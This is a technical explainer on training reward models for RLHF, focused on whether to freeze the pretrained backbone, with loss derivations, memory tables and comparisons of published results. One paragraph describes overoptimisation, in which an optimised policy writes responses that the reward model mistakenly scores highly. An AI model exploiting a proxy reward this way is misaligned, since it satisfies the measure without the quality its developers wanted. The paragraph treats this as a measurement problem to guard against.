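# How much of a pretrained backbone to freeze when training reward models

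## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to freeze its backbone?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher the more people would prefer the response. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model, called the policy, learns to write responses that score well. People cannot rate every response generated in training, so the reward model scores them instead.

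Builders usually start a reward model from a network pretrained on a very large body of text or images. They replace its output layer with a small scoring layer, called the reward head, and keep the rest, called the backbone. They then train the model on preference pairs, each of which contains two responses to the same prompt, with one labelled as better. Before training, they have to decide which of the backbone's weights to freeze. Freezing a weight means holding it at its pretrained value while other parts of the model train.

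RLHF is still a main use of reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models with reinforcement learning, describes a reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model with 72 billion weights. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) lists newer uses outside training, including filtering synthetic data, routing the steps of an agent's work, and supervising reasoning while a model is answering. These uses require compute for the reward model on every query, rather than only during an RLHF training run, which gives builders a reason to replace large reward models with small or shared backbones.

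### From language model to reward model

A language model has two parts, in the description that Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give. The backbone turns a text into a vector of numbers, the hidden state h. An unembedding matrix then turns h into a score for every token (word or piece of a word) that could come next. To make a reward model, the builder removes the unembedding matrix and puts a single vector w, as long as h, in its place:

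r(x, y) = w·h(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, and r the reward. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the reward model for OpenAI's InstructGPT this way, starting from a GPT-3 model with 6 billion weights. The hidden state usually comes from the last non-padding token of the response, because in a left-to-right model only that token's hidden state depends on the whole text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as the default design. Variants include heads with their own hidden layer and heads that take input from several layers of the backbone.

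Training needs a rule that connects scores to preferences. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response to the rejected one at σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

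loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the labeled winner of a pair scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5. The gap is 1, the model's confidence in the winner is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If further training changes the scores to 2.2 and 0.2, the gap is 2, the confidence is 88%, and the loss is 0.13. Equal scores give 50% confidence and a loss of 0.693, which is roughly where a new head starts. A gap of 1 in the wrong direction gives a loss of 1.31. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the gap, confidence or loss, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their model's scores so that responses written by their own labelers averaged zero.

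The loss never quite reaches zero, so more training can keep widening the score gaps within pairs that the model already orders correctly. This can cause overfitting. Lambert notes that most builders stop after one pass over the data, and *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that one pass worked better than longer schedules.

For each pair, a training step changes the head in the direction h_chosen − h_rejected, by an amount proportional to 1 minus the model's confidence in the chosen response (0.27 at a reward gap of 1, 0.12 at a gap of 2). With a frozen backbone, both hidden states are constants, and training can only change how w weights their coordinates. If the backbone maps two responses to the same hidden state, no head can separate them. With a trainable backbone, the same loss also moves the chosen response's hidden state along w and the rejected response's against it. The model can then learn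 distinctions it didn't learn in pretraining, though it can also lose some it already had.

### The four choices

In practice, memory often determines how much of the backbone to freeze. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) divides memory use into the weights, the gradients and optimizer state, and the activations. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change to each trainable weight that would lower the loss. The optimizer state is the data kept by the algorithm that applies those changes. Activations are intermediate results of the forward pass (from text to score) that the backward pass (from loss to gradients) reuses.

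*ZeRO* (2019) gives the standard memory count for mixed-precision training with Adam, the usual optimizer. Each trained weight takes 16 bytes, not counting activations: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient and 12 for optimizer state. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same figures. A frozen weight needs only its own 2 bytes, or fewer if it is compressed.

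Head-only training freezes the whole backbone and trains only the reward head. Researchers call it linear probing when the head is linear. No weight below the head needs a gradient, so the backward pass can skip the backbone, as *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) proves for frozen lower layers in general. The builder can also run the backbone once over the data, save the hidden states and train the head on them. *OR Else* (2026) trains a two-layer network of about a million weights as the head on a frozen Llama-3.2-1B backbone compressed to 4 bits per weight. This is not linear probing because the head has a hidden layer.

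Partial freezing keeps some backbone layers or components fixed and trains the rest along with the head. Usually the lower layers are fixed, because they are thought to hold general features of language and the upper layers more task-specific ones. The backward pass stops at the lowest trainable layer, so training only the top half of the layers takes half the backward steps. It also takes less activation memory. However, many builders use gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing activations during the backward pass. According to the *Categorical Atlas*, one common Hugging Face set-up for checkpointing sends gradients all the way down to the input embeddings, which eliminates the activation savings from training only the top layers.

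Adapters leave every pretrained weight where it was and add new trainable ones. The most common adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. For a frozen weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the adapted layer uses

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a scaling constant. (The r here is the rank, a small whole number that the builder picks, and has nothing to do with the reward.) B starts at zero, so the adapted backbone begins training exactly equal to the pretrained one. Only A, B and the reward head receive gradients. On GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, about what the frozen weights alone occupy at 2 bytes each. After training, the builder can add BA into W₀, and the model then runs at its original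 speed.

LoRA saves less on activations and computation, because gradients still have to pass through the frozen matrices to reach adapters in earlier layers. *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression* (2025) reports that with LoRA on LLaMA2-7B, the gradients and optimizer state took under 1 gigabyte, while activation memory stayed high. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts three equally large multiplications per weight matrix in full training: one for the forward pass, one to pass the gradient to earlier layers, and one to compute the matrix's own gradient. LoRA replaces the third with a much smaller computation, so it does slightly more than two thirds of the work.

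Full fine-tuning trains every weight of the backbone together with the head, which takes 16 bytes of memory per weight. For example, *CRISP* (2026), a project on judging whether answers are culturally appropriate, adds a new linear head to Qwen3 backbones of 0.6 and 4 billion weights and trains all the weights.

The table shows this accounting for a backbone with 8 billion weights and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. The LoRA row is scaled down from Thinking Machines' count of 0.70 billion adapter weights for Llama-3.1-8B at rank 256, with an adapter on every layer.

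| Choice | Trainable weights | Weights, gradients and optimizer state | Backbone activations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-only, linear | 4,096 | 16 GB | None |
| Partial freezing, top quarter trained | 2 billion | 44 GB | Top quarter |
| LoRA, rank 8, all layers | about 22 million | about 16.4 GB | Most layers, somewhat reduced |
| Full fine-tuning | 8 billion | 128 GB | All layers |

Ranking these methods by how freely they let the backbone change therefore gives a different order from ranking them by memory use. Partial freezing of this kind trains about ninety times as many weights as LoRA and needs far more memory for them, even though it leaves three quarters of the backbone untouched and LoRA alters every layer.

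Full fine-tuning of a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns trains all 16.8 million of its weights. LoRA of rank 8 instead trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 added weights, or 0.4% as many. A linear reward head for the entire model has 4,096 weights, a sixteenth of what LoRA adds to that one matrix.

Builders also combine these choices. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trains LoRA weights together with a new linear scoring layer, as is usual with adapters. Pan froze the lower layers of small models and in some runs also used DoRA, a LoRA variant that treats the size and direction of the weights separately. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3 as an ordinary reward model with LoRA on 95,017 preference pairs. They then froze everything and fitted five linear heads, for qualities such as accuracy and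 clarity, on saved hidden states. Because their "frozen backbone" had already learned from preferences, the results give little evidence about a backbone fresh from pretraining. The literature uses "frozen backbone" for both cases, so it is worth checking which one a study used.

### Trainable weights and distance moved

The four choices only loosely determine how far the model ends up from its pretrained state, because the learning rate also matters. Adam changes each trainable weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so a thousand steps at a rate of 0.00001 can move a weight by about 0.01 at most, and the same number of steps at 0.0001 by about 0.1. Builders also use different rates for different methods. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

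The measurements so far support this point, though they come from models other than reward models. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, adapted CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to new image-recognition tasks, then measured how much of its original accuracy on another task it kept. On satellite images, full fine-tuning preserved 55.0% of that accuracy at the lowest learning rate and 3.7% at the highest, although the same weights were trainable. Training only the last block at a high rate changed the encoder's weights more in total than full fine-tuning at a moderate rate, yet it preserved 83.8% of the accuracy, compared with 22.3% for full fine-tuning. The number of trainable weights therefore did not predict how much the weights changed in total, and that total did not predict the loss of accuracy, which also depended on where in the network the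 weights changed.

Results for language models are similar. In the reinforcement-learning comparison in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did. But *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found that full fine-tuning could also learn less and forget less at a lower learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that, among models trained to the same loss, those trained at lower rates kept more of their original abilities. A study that tests each method at a single learning rate may therefore be measuring the effect of the rate as much as the effect of freezing. This matters for any claim that freezing protects against feature distortion, the damage that fine-tuning can do to useful pretrained representations.

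### What counts as a good reward model

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the labelled winner higher. Guessing gives 50%, and Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a correct answer. Disagreement between labelers limits the accuracy a model can be expected to reach. An accuracy of 95% would be unrealistic on data like that of Ouyang and colleagues, whose labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their reward models reached 72.4% on preferences from the labelers who had supplied the training data and 69.6% on those from other labelers.

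A reward model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. When two responses' scores differ by 1, the model's confidence is about 73%, so the higher-scoring response should be the labelled winner in about that share of such pairs. Doubling every score would raise that confidence to 88% without changing accuracy, so a model can rank responses well and still be badly calibrated.

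Behaviour under distribution shift is how well accuracy and calibration hold up when prompts or responses differ from those in training. Razin and colleagues distinguish responses that are reworded or translated without changing their meaning from a change of subject, such as from general chat to mathematics or code. Either shift can occur without the other.

Resistance to optimisation is how well a reward model's scores keep tracking quality when responses are selected for high scores. The selection can happen through training a policy or through best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Both can produce responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Overoptimisation begins when the model's score, called the proxy reward, keeps rising while the gold reward, a better measure of quality, stalls or falls. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues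 penalised their policy for drifting from its starting point. Accuracy on a test set may not reveal the problem, because the test pairs usually come from earlier policies and an optimised policy can write responses unlike any of them.

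## Why could training fewer weights give a better reward model?

Full fine-tuning can leave the backbone unchanged, so a fully trained model can produce any score that a head on a frozen backbone can. If training fewer weights gives a better reward model, the reason must lie in how training uses limited data. Training can damage features that were already good. It can also fit noise in the preference pairs, and a model with more trainable weights fits more of that noise. The case for training more weights is that the pretrained features may lack something that people's preferences depend on.

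### How training damages good features

The argument about damage comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They studied a model simple enough to analyse exactly:

f(x) = vᵀBx

Here x is a vector that describes the input, the matrix B stands in for the backbone and turns x into a few features, and v is the linear head (w in the reward formula earlier). For one training example with target y and squared-error loss, the gradient on B is

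−2(y − vᵀBx) · v xᵀ

The part in brackets is the current error. The factor v xᵀ moves the features along v, and a new head is usually random, so the first updates push the features in directions unrelated to the task. B also changes only along directions present in the training inputs. If an input u is at right angles to all of them, xᵀu is zero and the features Bu keep their pretrained values. But all inputs share the same head, so a head fitted to the altered features is also used to score inputs whose features never changed. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

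The Bradley-Terry loss gives the same structure. For one preference pair, the gradient on B is −(1 − p) · v (x_chosen − x_rejected)ᵀ, where p is the model's predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred. So the features change only along directions in which the two responses of some training pair differ.

For example, suppose two numbers describe each response, its correctness and its clarity, and people value each at 2 points per unit. The pretrained backbone adds the two numbers, so B = (1, 1), and a head of v = 2 would score every response correctly. The training responses vary only in correctness, and the input (1, 0) has the target 2. The test response is clear but not correct, (0, 1), and its true score is also 2.

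Head-only training gives v = 2, the solution to v × 1 = 2, and the resulting model scores both responses correctly. Full fine-tuning can also change the first entry of B, called b here. With very small steps, v² − b² keeps its starting value throughout training, and training stops when vb = 2. These two conditions give the results in the table.

| Training | Head at start | Head at end | B at end | Score of (1, 0) | Score of (0, 1) |
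|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | any | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Full | 0 | 1.25 | (1.60, 1) | 2 | 1.25 |
| Full | −2 | −2 | (−1, 1) | 2 | −2 |
| Full, from a trained head | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

All four models fit the training data perfectly. But starting from a head of −2, full fine-tuning flips the sign of the backbone's correctness entry instead of correcting the head, and the finished model penalises clarity. Early stopping doesn't help, because in the second row the score of the clear response equals v, which rises from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2.

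Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for inputs with many more dimensions than the training data cover. At every point during full fine-tuning,

√L ≥ √λ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ]

L is the expected squared error on shifted inputs, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of those inputs' second-moment matrix, k is the number of features, and w* is the true weights on the input. θ is the largest angle between the directions the pretrained features respond to and the directions missing from the training data. φ measures how far the starting head v₀ is from the ideal head v*, with φ² = |(v₀ᵀv*)² − (v*ᵀv*)²|. ε is the distance between the pretrained features and ideal ones.

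When ε is zero, full fine-tuning from a badly aligned head always leaves some error on shifted inputs, while head-only training leaves none. As ε grows, the bound weakens until it guarantees nothing, so the theorem applies only to good features. On inputs like the training data, full fine-tuning has the lower error under mild conditions if the features are at all imperfect, because it can adjust B until some head fits.

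They then tested this on image classifiers with ten distribution shifts, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs and paintings. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% on familiar images and 59.3% on shifted ones, against 82.9% and 66.2% for head-only training. Full fine-tuning won on only two shifted sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which were built to resemble the training data. When they used the shifted test images to choose the learning rate and stopping point, the gap narrowed, but full fine-tuning still trailed by 61.3% to 67.1%. The advantage of head-only training also depended on the quality of the pretrained features. With a weaker pretrained network, it scored 66% on shifted animal photographs, against 71% for full fine-tuning.

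The evidence for the mechanism itself is weaker. In the linear theory, features outside the span of the training data don't move at all. In the real network, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar animal photographs by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted ones by 0.0167, or 89% as far. The difference is in the predicted direction, but a deep network shares its weights across inputs much more than the linear model does.

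### Training the head first

As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues propose training the head on the frozen backbone, then unfreezing everything and continuing from there (last row of the table). Because the head is already well aligned when the backbone is unfrozen, there is little error left to change the features. Head-first training averaged 85.7% accuracy on familiar images and 68.9% on shifted ones, better than head-only training or full fine-tuning alone. It also moved the features nearly twenty times less than ordinary full fine-tuning, and it adds little compute. The paper's proof that the method works covers only perfect features, for which head-only training would already be enough.

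*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extended the analysis to language models. It used the neural tangent kernel, a first-order approximation of training that treats the network's output as linear in its weights near the starting point. The analysis showed that features move less after head training because the head has grown, as well as because the remaining errors are smaller. On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the norm of the head's weights rose from 0.78 to 31. With a head ten times as large, a training step moves the features ten times as far, but that movement changes the outputs a hundred times as much. The same improvement therefore takes a tenth of the feature movement.

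The paper's experiments used RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 text-classification datasets. Training the head first beat ordinary fine-tuning both on text like the training data and on text that differed from it. Artificially enlarging the head before fine-tuning almost always made the features change less. With LoRA, training the head first also cut feature movement on RTE from 10.6 to 4.6. This fits the paper's result for the linear model, where early LoRA training behaves like full fine-tuning with the feature-learning part scaled by a constant. On this account, an adapter trained with a random head can distort features too. The large head makes the model overconfident, but rescaling the outputs can correct this.

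Whether the features should move only a little depends on how well they already suit the task. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, object that Kumar and colleagues assume the pretrained features are already close to ideal. They show that the errors remaining when full fine-tuning begins, which they call energy, limit how far the features can move. If the head has already been trained to fit its data perfectly, no energy remains and full fine-tuning changes almost nothing. When they moved a network pretrained on ImageNet to another image dataset, they got the best result by stopping head training before it converged. They recommend tuning the length of head training and making it shorter when the features need to adapt more.

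Reward models are unlikely to run out of energy in this way, because preference labels are noisy and even a well-calibrated head leaves some error on every pair. Ren and colleagues note that a linear head that can't reach high training accuracy also does little to preserve the features afterwards. Head-first training may therefore protect a reward model less than it protected the image classifiers, whose heads could fit most of the training labels.

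None of these three studies trained a reward model. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, applied the argument to reward heads, which usually start with random weights. They found some support for it with 8,000 training pairs but not with larger sets.

### Fewer weights and estimation error

Freezing the backbone could help even if training never damaged a feature, because it tends to lower variance, the error that comes from training on one particular finite sample. It also tends to raise bias, the error that would remain with unlimited data because the model can't represent the truth.

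For a linear head on fixed features, the variance part has a known size. Training such a head is logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, measure its error as the average squared mistake in the score gaps:

error = (1/n) Σ [(θ̂ − θ*) · (h_A − h_B)]²

The sum runs over n preference pairs, h_A and h_B are the hidden states of the two responses, θ* is the true head, and θ̂ is the learned one. Earlier work showed that even the best possible method has a worst-case error proportional to d/n, where d is the number of features. A head on Llama-3.2-1B has d = 2,048, so going from 10,000 pairs to 100,000 lowers d/n from 0.20 to 0.02. A backbone with twice as many features needs twice as many pairs to reach the same d/n.

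Yao and colleagues show that the error falls if the true head is sparse, meaning only k of its d weights are nonzero. The table gives their rates without constants.

| Assumption | Method | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Best possible | d/n |
| k non-zero weights | Best possible, by trying every set of k features | (k/n) log(d/k) |
| k non-zero weights | ℓ1 penalty | √((k/n) log d) |
| k non-zero weights, features not too redundant | ℓ1 penalty | (k/n) log d |

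Trying every set of features is infeasible at this size, so the practical substitute is an ℓ1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss and drives many weights to exactly zero. Its faster rate holds only if small groups of features are not close to copies of one another in the data, and nothing guarantees this for a language model's hidden states.

With the backbone frozen, Yao and colleagues trained only the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B on between 800 and 3,200 pairs. They used two datasets, rm-static with machine-written responses and SHP with human-written ones. They set the penalty by formula at 0.5/√n instead of tuning it, and accuracy was at least 3% higher than with an unpenalised head. On rm-static, the trained head kept about 4.5% of its weights at 800 pairs and 7.5% at 3,200, or roughly 92 and 154 features. For 92 features, k log(d/k) is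 about 285 instead of 2,048, which would cut the number of pairs needed to about a seventh.

That saving depends on the true head being sparse, which the experiment doesn't establish. The penalty sets some weights to zero whether or not the true head is sparse, and it weakens as the sample grows, so more weights stay nonzero. Yao and colleagues motivate sparsity by noting that a person choosing a phone may care about only a few of its attributes. But a single quality such as correctness may be spread over hundreds of coordinates of a hidden state, so a preference that is simple to describe can still need a dense head. The accuracy gain is good evidence that unpenalised heads overfit at these sample sizes, but a different penalty might have helped as much.

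They also applied the penalty to the head during full fine-tuning. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs (three for the largest model).

| Backbone | rm-static, no penalty | rm-static, ℓ1 | SHP, no penalty | SHP, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 67.3 |

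The gains of 0.8 to 1.3 points are probably somewhat inflated, because for each model Yao and colleagues report the penalty strength with the highest average accuracy, out of about a dozen, against a single unpenalised baseline. Their theory assumes fixed features, so it doesn't cover a trainable backbone, which can partly offset a penalty on the head by making its hidden states larger while the head shrinks. The two experiments also don't settle whether to freeze the backbone, because the frozen runs used at most 3,200 pairs and had no fully trained counterpart at the same size.

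The number of trainable weights can't stand in for d in full fine-tuning. With 8 billion weights and 100,000 pairs, the ratio would be 80,000 and full fine-tuning would fail, but in practice it works. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) offers an explanation. Early in training, a very wide network learns mainly along the few directions in weight space that most affect its outputs, so stopping early limits the model's effective flexibility. Sun and Raskutti prove that with a well-chosen stopping time, the squared error of a fully fine-tuned transformer falls at least as fast as 1/√N for N examples, whatever the number of weights. Their result is for regression with training and test data from the same distribution, so it doesn't conflict with Kumar and colleagues' finding that early stopping fails to fix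 distortion on shifted inputs. It does mean that one short pass over the data already provides some of the variance reduction that freezing is meant to provide.

A head with hidden layers can represent rewards that aren't linear in the features, but the guarantees are much weaker. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove that such a head, trained on fixed embeddings with the Bradley-Terry loss, converges to the true preference probabilities. Score differences converge as well, though more slowly for pairs in which one response is almost certain to win. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error in the probabilities is at most

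n^(−a/(a + d)), with a = (1 + α)β

where β measures how smooth the true reward is and α how rare near-certain preferences are. If a = 4 and d = 4, the exponent is −1/2, and halving the bound takes four times as many pairs. With the same smoothness and d = 2,048, halving it takes 2^513 times as many. Real training does far better than that, presumably because rewards vary along far fewer than 2,048 directions. The theorem shows that the method is sound in the limit, but it gives no useful estimate of how many pairs a builder needs.

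### What no head can recover

Sun and colleagues assume that the true reward is a function of the embedding, and Yao and colleagues assume that this function is linear. The argument against freezing is that these assumptions may be false. A backbone pretrained to predict the next token may discard or blur distinctions that people care about. A head with hidden layers may still extract a distinction that the embedding encodes nonlinearly, but no head can recover one that the embedding lacks.

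Suppose that half of all pairs depend on a quality that the hidden state records, and that a good head gets 80% of those right. The other half depend on a quality that it doesn't record, so the head can only guess and gets 50% right. Overall accuracy then can't exceed 65%, however many pairs the head is trained on. Full fine-tuning can exceed this limit because the lower layers can learn to pass on information they used to drop. Yang and colleagues similarly take the low accuracy of their frozen baseline as a sign that pretrained features alone are not enough.

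Together, the two kinds of error imply a crossover, a number of pairs above which full training beats freezing. Suppose, as an invented example, that a frozen model's error is 0.10 + 2,000/n and a fully trained model's is 0.02 + 10,000/n, where n is the number of pairs. The frozen model is better below 100,000 pairs and worse above. Nobody can compute the real crossover from theory, but a builder can look for signs of it. If a head's accuracy is still climbing as pairs are added, the amount of data is limiting it. If accuracy has flattened well below the rate at which labelers agree with one another, the features or the head's form are the more likely cause. Training a more flexible head on the same saved hidden states takes little compute and can show which of the two is responsible.

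Freezing also doesn't stop the head from learning the wrong rule. If longer responses usually win in the training pairs, a head trained on perfect features can learn to reward length, and it will keep doing so on inputs where length no longer matters. Kumar and colleagues' comparison excludes this case by assuming that one true rule holds for both familiar and shifted inputs and that good features make it easy to find. Preferences may not fit these assumptions, since people want different things from a casual chat than from a proof.

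### When freezing should help

According to the theory, freezing should work better when preference pairs are few, the backbone's features already capture what people prefer, and the responses to be scored differ a lot from those in training. Training the backbone should work better when pairs are plentiful, the features are weak for the task, or the model will only score responses like those it was trained on. Kumar and colleagues expected the advantage of freezing under distribution shift to grow as pretraining improves. If they are right, results from older and smaller backbones understate that advantage.

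These predictions concern the two ends of the range. Kumar and colleagues' model has one layer of features and one head, so it can't show which layers to freeze, and they list using different learning rates for different layers as an open problem. Ren and colleagues come closest to an answer. They suggest a heuristic for when the upper layers are too specific to the pretraining task, which is to reinitialise those layers and train them as part of the head, on the assumption that lower layers hold features common to many tasks. They leave the number of layers to trial and error.

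## When is it enough to train only the reward head?

A reward model with only its head trained usually scores several points lower than one whose backbone is also trained, at least when both use the same ordinary preference pairs and the backbone has never been trained as a reward model. The gap narrows when labels are few or noisy, or when the pairs isolate a quality that the frozen features already encode. Training only the head can also be enough when the backbone has already been trained on preferences, as in several well-known "frozen" reward models.

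### Frozen and unfrozen on the same pairs

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test on a language model. They trained reward models from Gemma-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, on 8,000, 40,000 and 400,000 preference pairs from the large Unified-Feedback collection. They measured accuracy on 8,000 held-out pairs from the same collection and on two datasets with different prompts and responses. HHH-Alignment tests for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot answers. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

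| Training pairs | Unified-Feedback, frozen | Unified-Feedback, unfrozen | HHH, frozen | HHH, unfrozen | MT-Bench, frozen | MT-Bench, unfrozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 62.2 | 66.1 | 68.8 | 65.1 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| 40,000 | 63.9 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| 400,000 | 63.8 | 72.1 | 66.4 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 71.2 |

On the familiar data, the unfrozen model was more accurate at every training-set size, and its lead grew from 3.9 points to 8.3. With 8,000 test pairs, the standard error of such a gap is about 0.75 points, so the choice of test pairs can't explain the lead. The frozen model stayed at about 64% when the training data grew from 40,000 pairs to 400,000, while the unfrozen model gained 3.3 points. The frozen model's head already had a hidden layer, so the limit is more likely to be in the features than in the head. If freezing is ever better for this backbone and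 these data, it is with fewer than 8,000 training pairs.

Yang and colleagues take the 8,000-pair row as evidence that fine-tuning distorted the pretrained features, because the unfrozen model did worse on unfamiliar data. But it did worse only on HHH-Alignment. On MT-Bench it scored 0.1 points higher, which is a tie. HHH-Alignment is also very small. Its public release has 221 pairs in four groups, and Yang and colleagues average the accuracies of the four. If a model's true accuracy is p in each group, the standard error of that average is

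¼ · √( p(1 − p) · (1/59 + 1/61 + 1/58 + 1/43) )

which is 3.2 points at p = 0.67. The gap between two models then has a standard error of about 4.5 points if their mistakes are unrelated. Mistakes on the same pairs usually overlap, which lowers the figure. If exactly one of the two models is right on a fifth of the pairs, it is about 3.0 points.

The frozen model's lead of 3.7 points, or about eight pairs, is around one standard error, which is too little to support a claim about distortion. The unfrozen model's lead of 7.0 points at 400,000 pairs is between 1.6 and 2.3 standard errors by the same two calculations. Neither calculation includes the variation between training runs, which the tables don't report.

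The set-up also limits the comparison. Yang and colleagues trained the "unfrozen" model using a rank-32 LoRA adapter and a linear head, so the table compares training a head alone with training a head and an adapter, not with full fine-tuning. They used a learning rate of 0.00001 for both models, which is low for LoRA and very low for a new head; *OR Else* used a rate twenty times as high. Two passes over 8,000 pairs in batches of 16 take 1,000 steps, in which a head weight can move by about 0.01 at most, so the frozen model may have been undertrained on the smallest training set. On the largest set, it trained for fifty times as many steps and still didn't pass 64%, so the low rate probably doesn't explain the plateau.

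The head in *OR Else* did no better, even at its higher learning rate. After three passes over 8,000 pairs, it ordered only 60–61% of its own training pairs correctly. Training accuracy that low rules out overfitting, even though the head has a million weights. Either the compressed Llama features lack the information the labels depend on, or training stopped too early.

### The same comparison on images

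*DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns Stable Diffusion 3.5, a transformer that generates images, into a reward model for images. It adds a little noise to the finished image, because the generator was trained on noisy images, and runs it through the backbone together with the prompt. At several layers, it averages the hidden states across the image, and a small network turns these averages into a score.

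The table compares a version that trains only this head, which has about 10 million weights, with versions that also train the backbone. The last row is CLIP, the image-text matching model, without any preference training. The figures are pairwise accuracy in percent on four sets of human preferences.

| Backbone | Trained on preferences | ImageReward | PickScore | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
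| SD3.5-Large, 8.1 billion weights | Head only | 57.5 | 60.9 | 78.0 | 72.3 |
| SD3.5-Large, 8.1 billion weights | Backbone and head | 67.0 | 66.7 | 85.6 | 77.6 |
| SD3.5-Medium, 2.5 billion weights | Backbone and head | 57.9 | 60.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | Nothing | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |

Training the large backbone added between 5.3 and 9.5 points. The head-only model did far better than CLIP on the two HPD sets but no better on ImageReward and PickScore. It scored about the same as a fully trained backbone less than a third of its size. By the memory count given earlier, the frozen large backbone needs about 16 gigabytes during training and the trained small one about 40, but the small one uses less compute per score. Training a small backbone may therefore be better than freezing a large one if the model will score many images.

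Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, made a similar comparison and gave each method its own learning rate. They built the reward models on Qwen3-VL-2B, which reads images and text, and trained them on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a set of AI-labelled preferences between answers about images. Full fine-tuning, with only the image encoder frozen, reached 68.6% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 57.7% for a linear head on the frozen backbone. On VL-RewardBench, the figures were 72.7% and 67.2% after Li and colleagues removed test items that overlapped the training data.

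The linear head did much better when trained on a different kind of pair. Li and colleagues took human-written image captions and made a worse version of each, for example by changing the colour of a fence. With 15,000 of these pairs, the linear head reached 74.7% on the cleaned VL-RewardBench, level with the model they had fully trained on RLAIF-V. On the five Multimodal RewardBench categories they use to compare heads, it scored 57.4%, compared with 54.4% for the linear head trained on RLAIF-V and 61.3% for the fully trained model.

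The kind of pair is a plausible explanation, but it may not be the whole one, because the edited captions also contain more than twice as much text as the RLAIF-V answers. Two ordinary responses differ in length, style and content at once, and the head has to learn from noisy labels which of these mattered. An edited caption differs from the original in one detail, and the pretrained features in this experiment evidently encoded such details well.

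### Few labels and noisy labels

The theory in the previous section predicts that freezing will do relatively well when labels are scarce or unreliable. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by saving hidden states from Gemma-2B and training small models on them. These included a three-layer network with fewer than 0.6 million weights and LightGBM, a standard method that combines many decision trees. The paper compared them with a reward model made by fine-tuning Gemma-2B itself with rank-8 LoRA.

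Sun and colleagues took preference labels from an existing reward model and added simulated errors, more often for responses of similar quality. The share of wrong labels ranged from about 5% to 45%, and the number of pairs from 500 to 10,000. When labels were few or very noisy, the small models matched or beat the LoRA model. Their results also varied less from run to run. With more and cleaner labels, the small models kept up on prompts that test for harmlessness but fell behind on prompts that test for helpfulness, where the LoRA model gained more from better labels. Harmfulness may be easier to read from pretrained features, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

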